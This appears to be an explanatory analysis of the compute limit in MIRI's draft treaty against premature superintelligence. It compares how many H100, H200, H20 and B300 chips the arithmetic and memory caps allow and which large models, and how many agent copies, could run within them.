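*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a limit close to the lowest of the four levels. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

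*Article II*, on the website of the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines an H100-equivalent only by its arithmetic speed, 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI was concerned about training spread over many small clusters, but the memory limit matters at least as much for running models.

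| Chip | Allowed by arithmetic alone | Their memory | Allowed with the memory limit | Their memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | 9 | 1,269 GB |
| H20 | 107 | 10,272 GB | 13 | 1,248 GB |
| B300 | 6 | 1,728 GB | 4 | 1,152 GB |

Under the original definition, K3's 1,561-gigabyte file would have fit within the limit on every chip in the table except the H100. The limit would have allowed sixteen H200s, the number vLLM recommends for running K3. It was loosest for the H20, which is slow at arithmetic relative to its memory capacity. With Ant Group's set-up for DeepSeek's R1, the 107 H20s allowed could have run about 1,500 copies at 21 tokens per second each.

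Under the memory limit, V4 Pro's 865-gigabyte file still fits on all of these chips, but K3 no longer fits on any. Nine H200s would run about 13 agents at AA-AgentPerf's rate, and four B300s have room for about 77 AgentX sessions. The limit therefore allows one instance of V4 Pro with a small team of agents, but not a team of thousands.

The numbers in the first column depend on how inspectors measure arithmetic speed. The definition also gives the limit as a total processing performance of 253,440. A B300 scores about 60,000 by this measure because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so only four would be allowed instead of six. With the memory limit in place, four B300s are allowed under either measure.

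The limit of 16 H100s is mainly meant to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous model, and the draft deliberately lets people keep using existing ones. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V* explains that the number fits the draft's restrictions on training. Scher and colleagues would require approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the limit should also exempt most household and personal computers, since an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

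If someone did create a dangerous model the size of V4 Pro, this limit would not stop it from running on an unmonitored cluster. To prevent that, the limit would have to be below 865 gigabytes, and it would need to fall further as models became more efficient. If Byrnes is right, no practical limit on cluster size would be low enough, because a single gaming computer could run a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that better methods could weaken their agreement, which is why it also restricts research into more capable AI.

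### If models grow or become more efficient

Increasing a model's total parameters mainly raises the minimum hardware needed for one instance. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at K3's average of 4.5 bits each, would take up about 5,600 gigabytes, far above MIRI's memory limit. It would need at least 20 B300s, five times as many as V4 Pro. If it had the same number of active parameters and the same cache size as V4 Pro, running a million agents might take only slightly more hardware than with V4 Pro. The weights would fill about 27% of a GB300 rack's memory instead of 4%, still leaving plenty of room for caches.

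More active parameters have the opposite effect. A large workforce then needs more chips, but the smallest installation stays the same.

Developers are also making models smaller for a given level of ability. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, has less than half as many total parameters as V4 Pro. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 374 gigabytes and fit on two B300s. It also has at most a third as many active parameters, so a million agents might need about 6,000 GB300s instead of 17,400. Nobody has published an AA-AgentPerf count to confirm this.

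Larger models increase the advantage of new hardware. On AgentX, Nvidia found that the GB300 rack produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with V4 Pro, and roughly 80 times as much with K3. Suppose each K3 agent needs twice as much GB300 capacity as a V4 Pro agent, because K3 has about twice as many active parameters. A million K3 agents would then need about 35,000 GB300s or, at the 80-fold per-megawatt ratio, about 4.5 million H200s. That is more than all the H100s and H200s Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The H200 figure is probably too high, because K3's software is poorly tuned for older chips. Even so, running a million agents may be practical only on recent hardware, although two H200 servers can run an instance.

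Nvidia's next generation of chips should again reduce the number needed, especially for fast agents. Nvidia measured the Vera Rubin rack's 30-fold gain at 160 tokens per second per user.

If a more capable model needed ten times as many tokens to do a day of human work, one instance would still fit on the same server, but matching a given human workforce would take about ten times as many chips.
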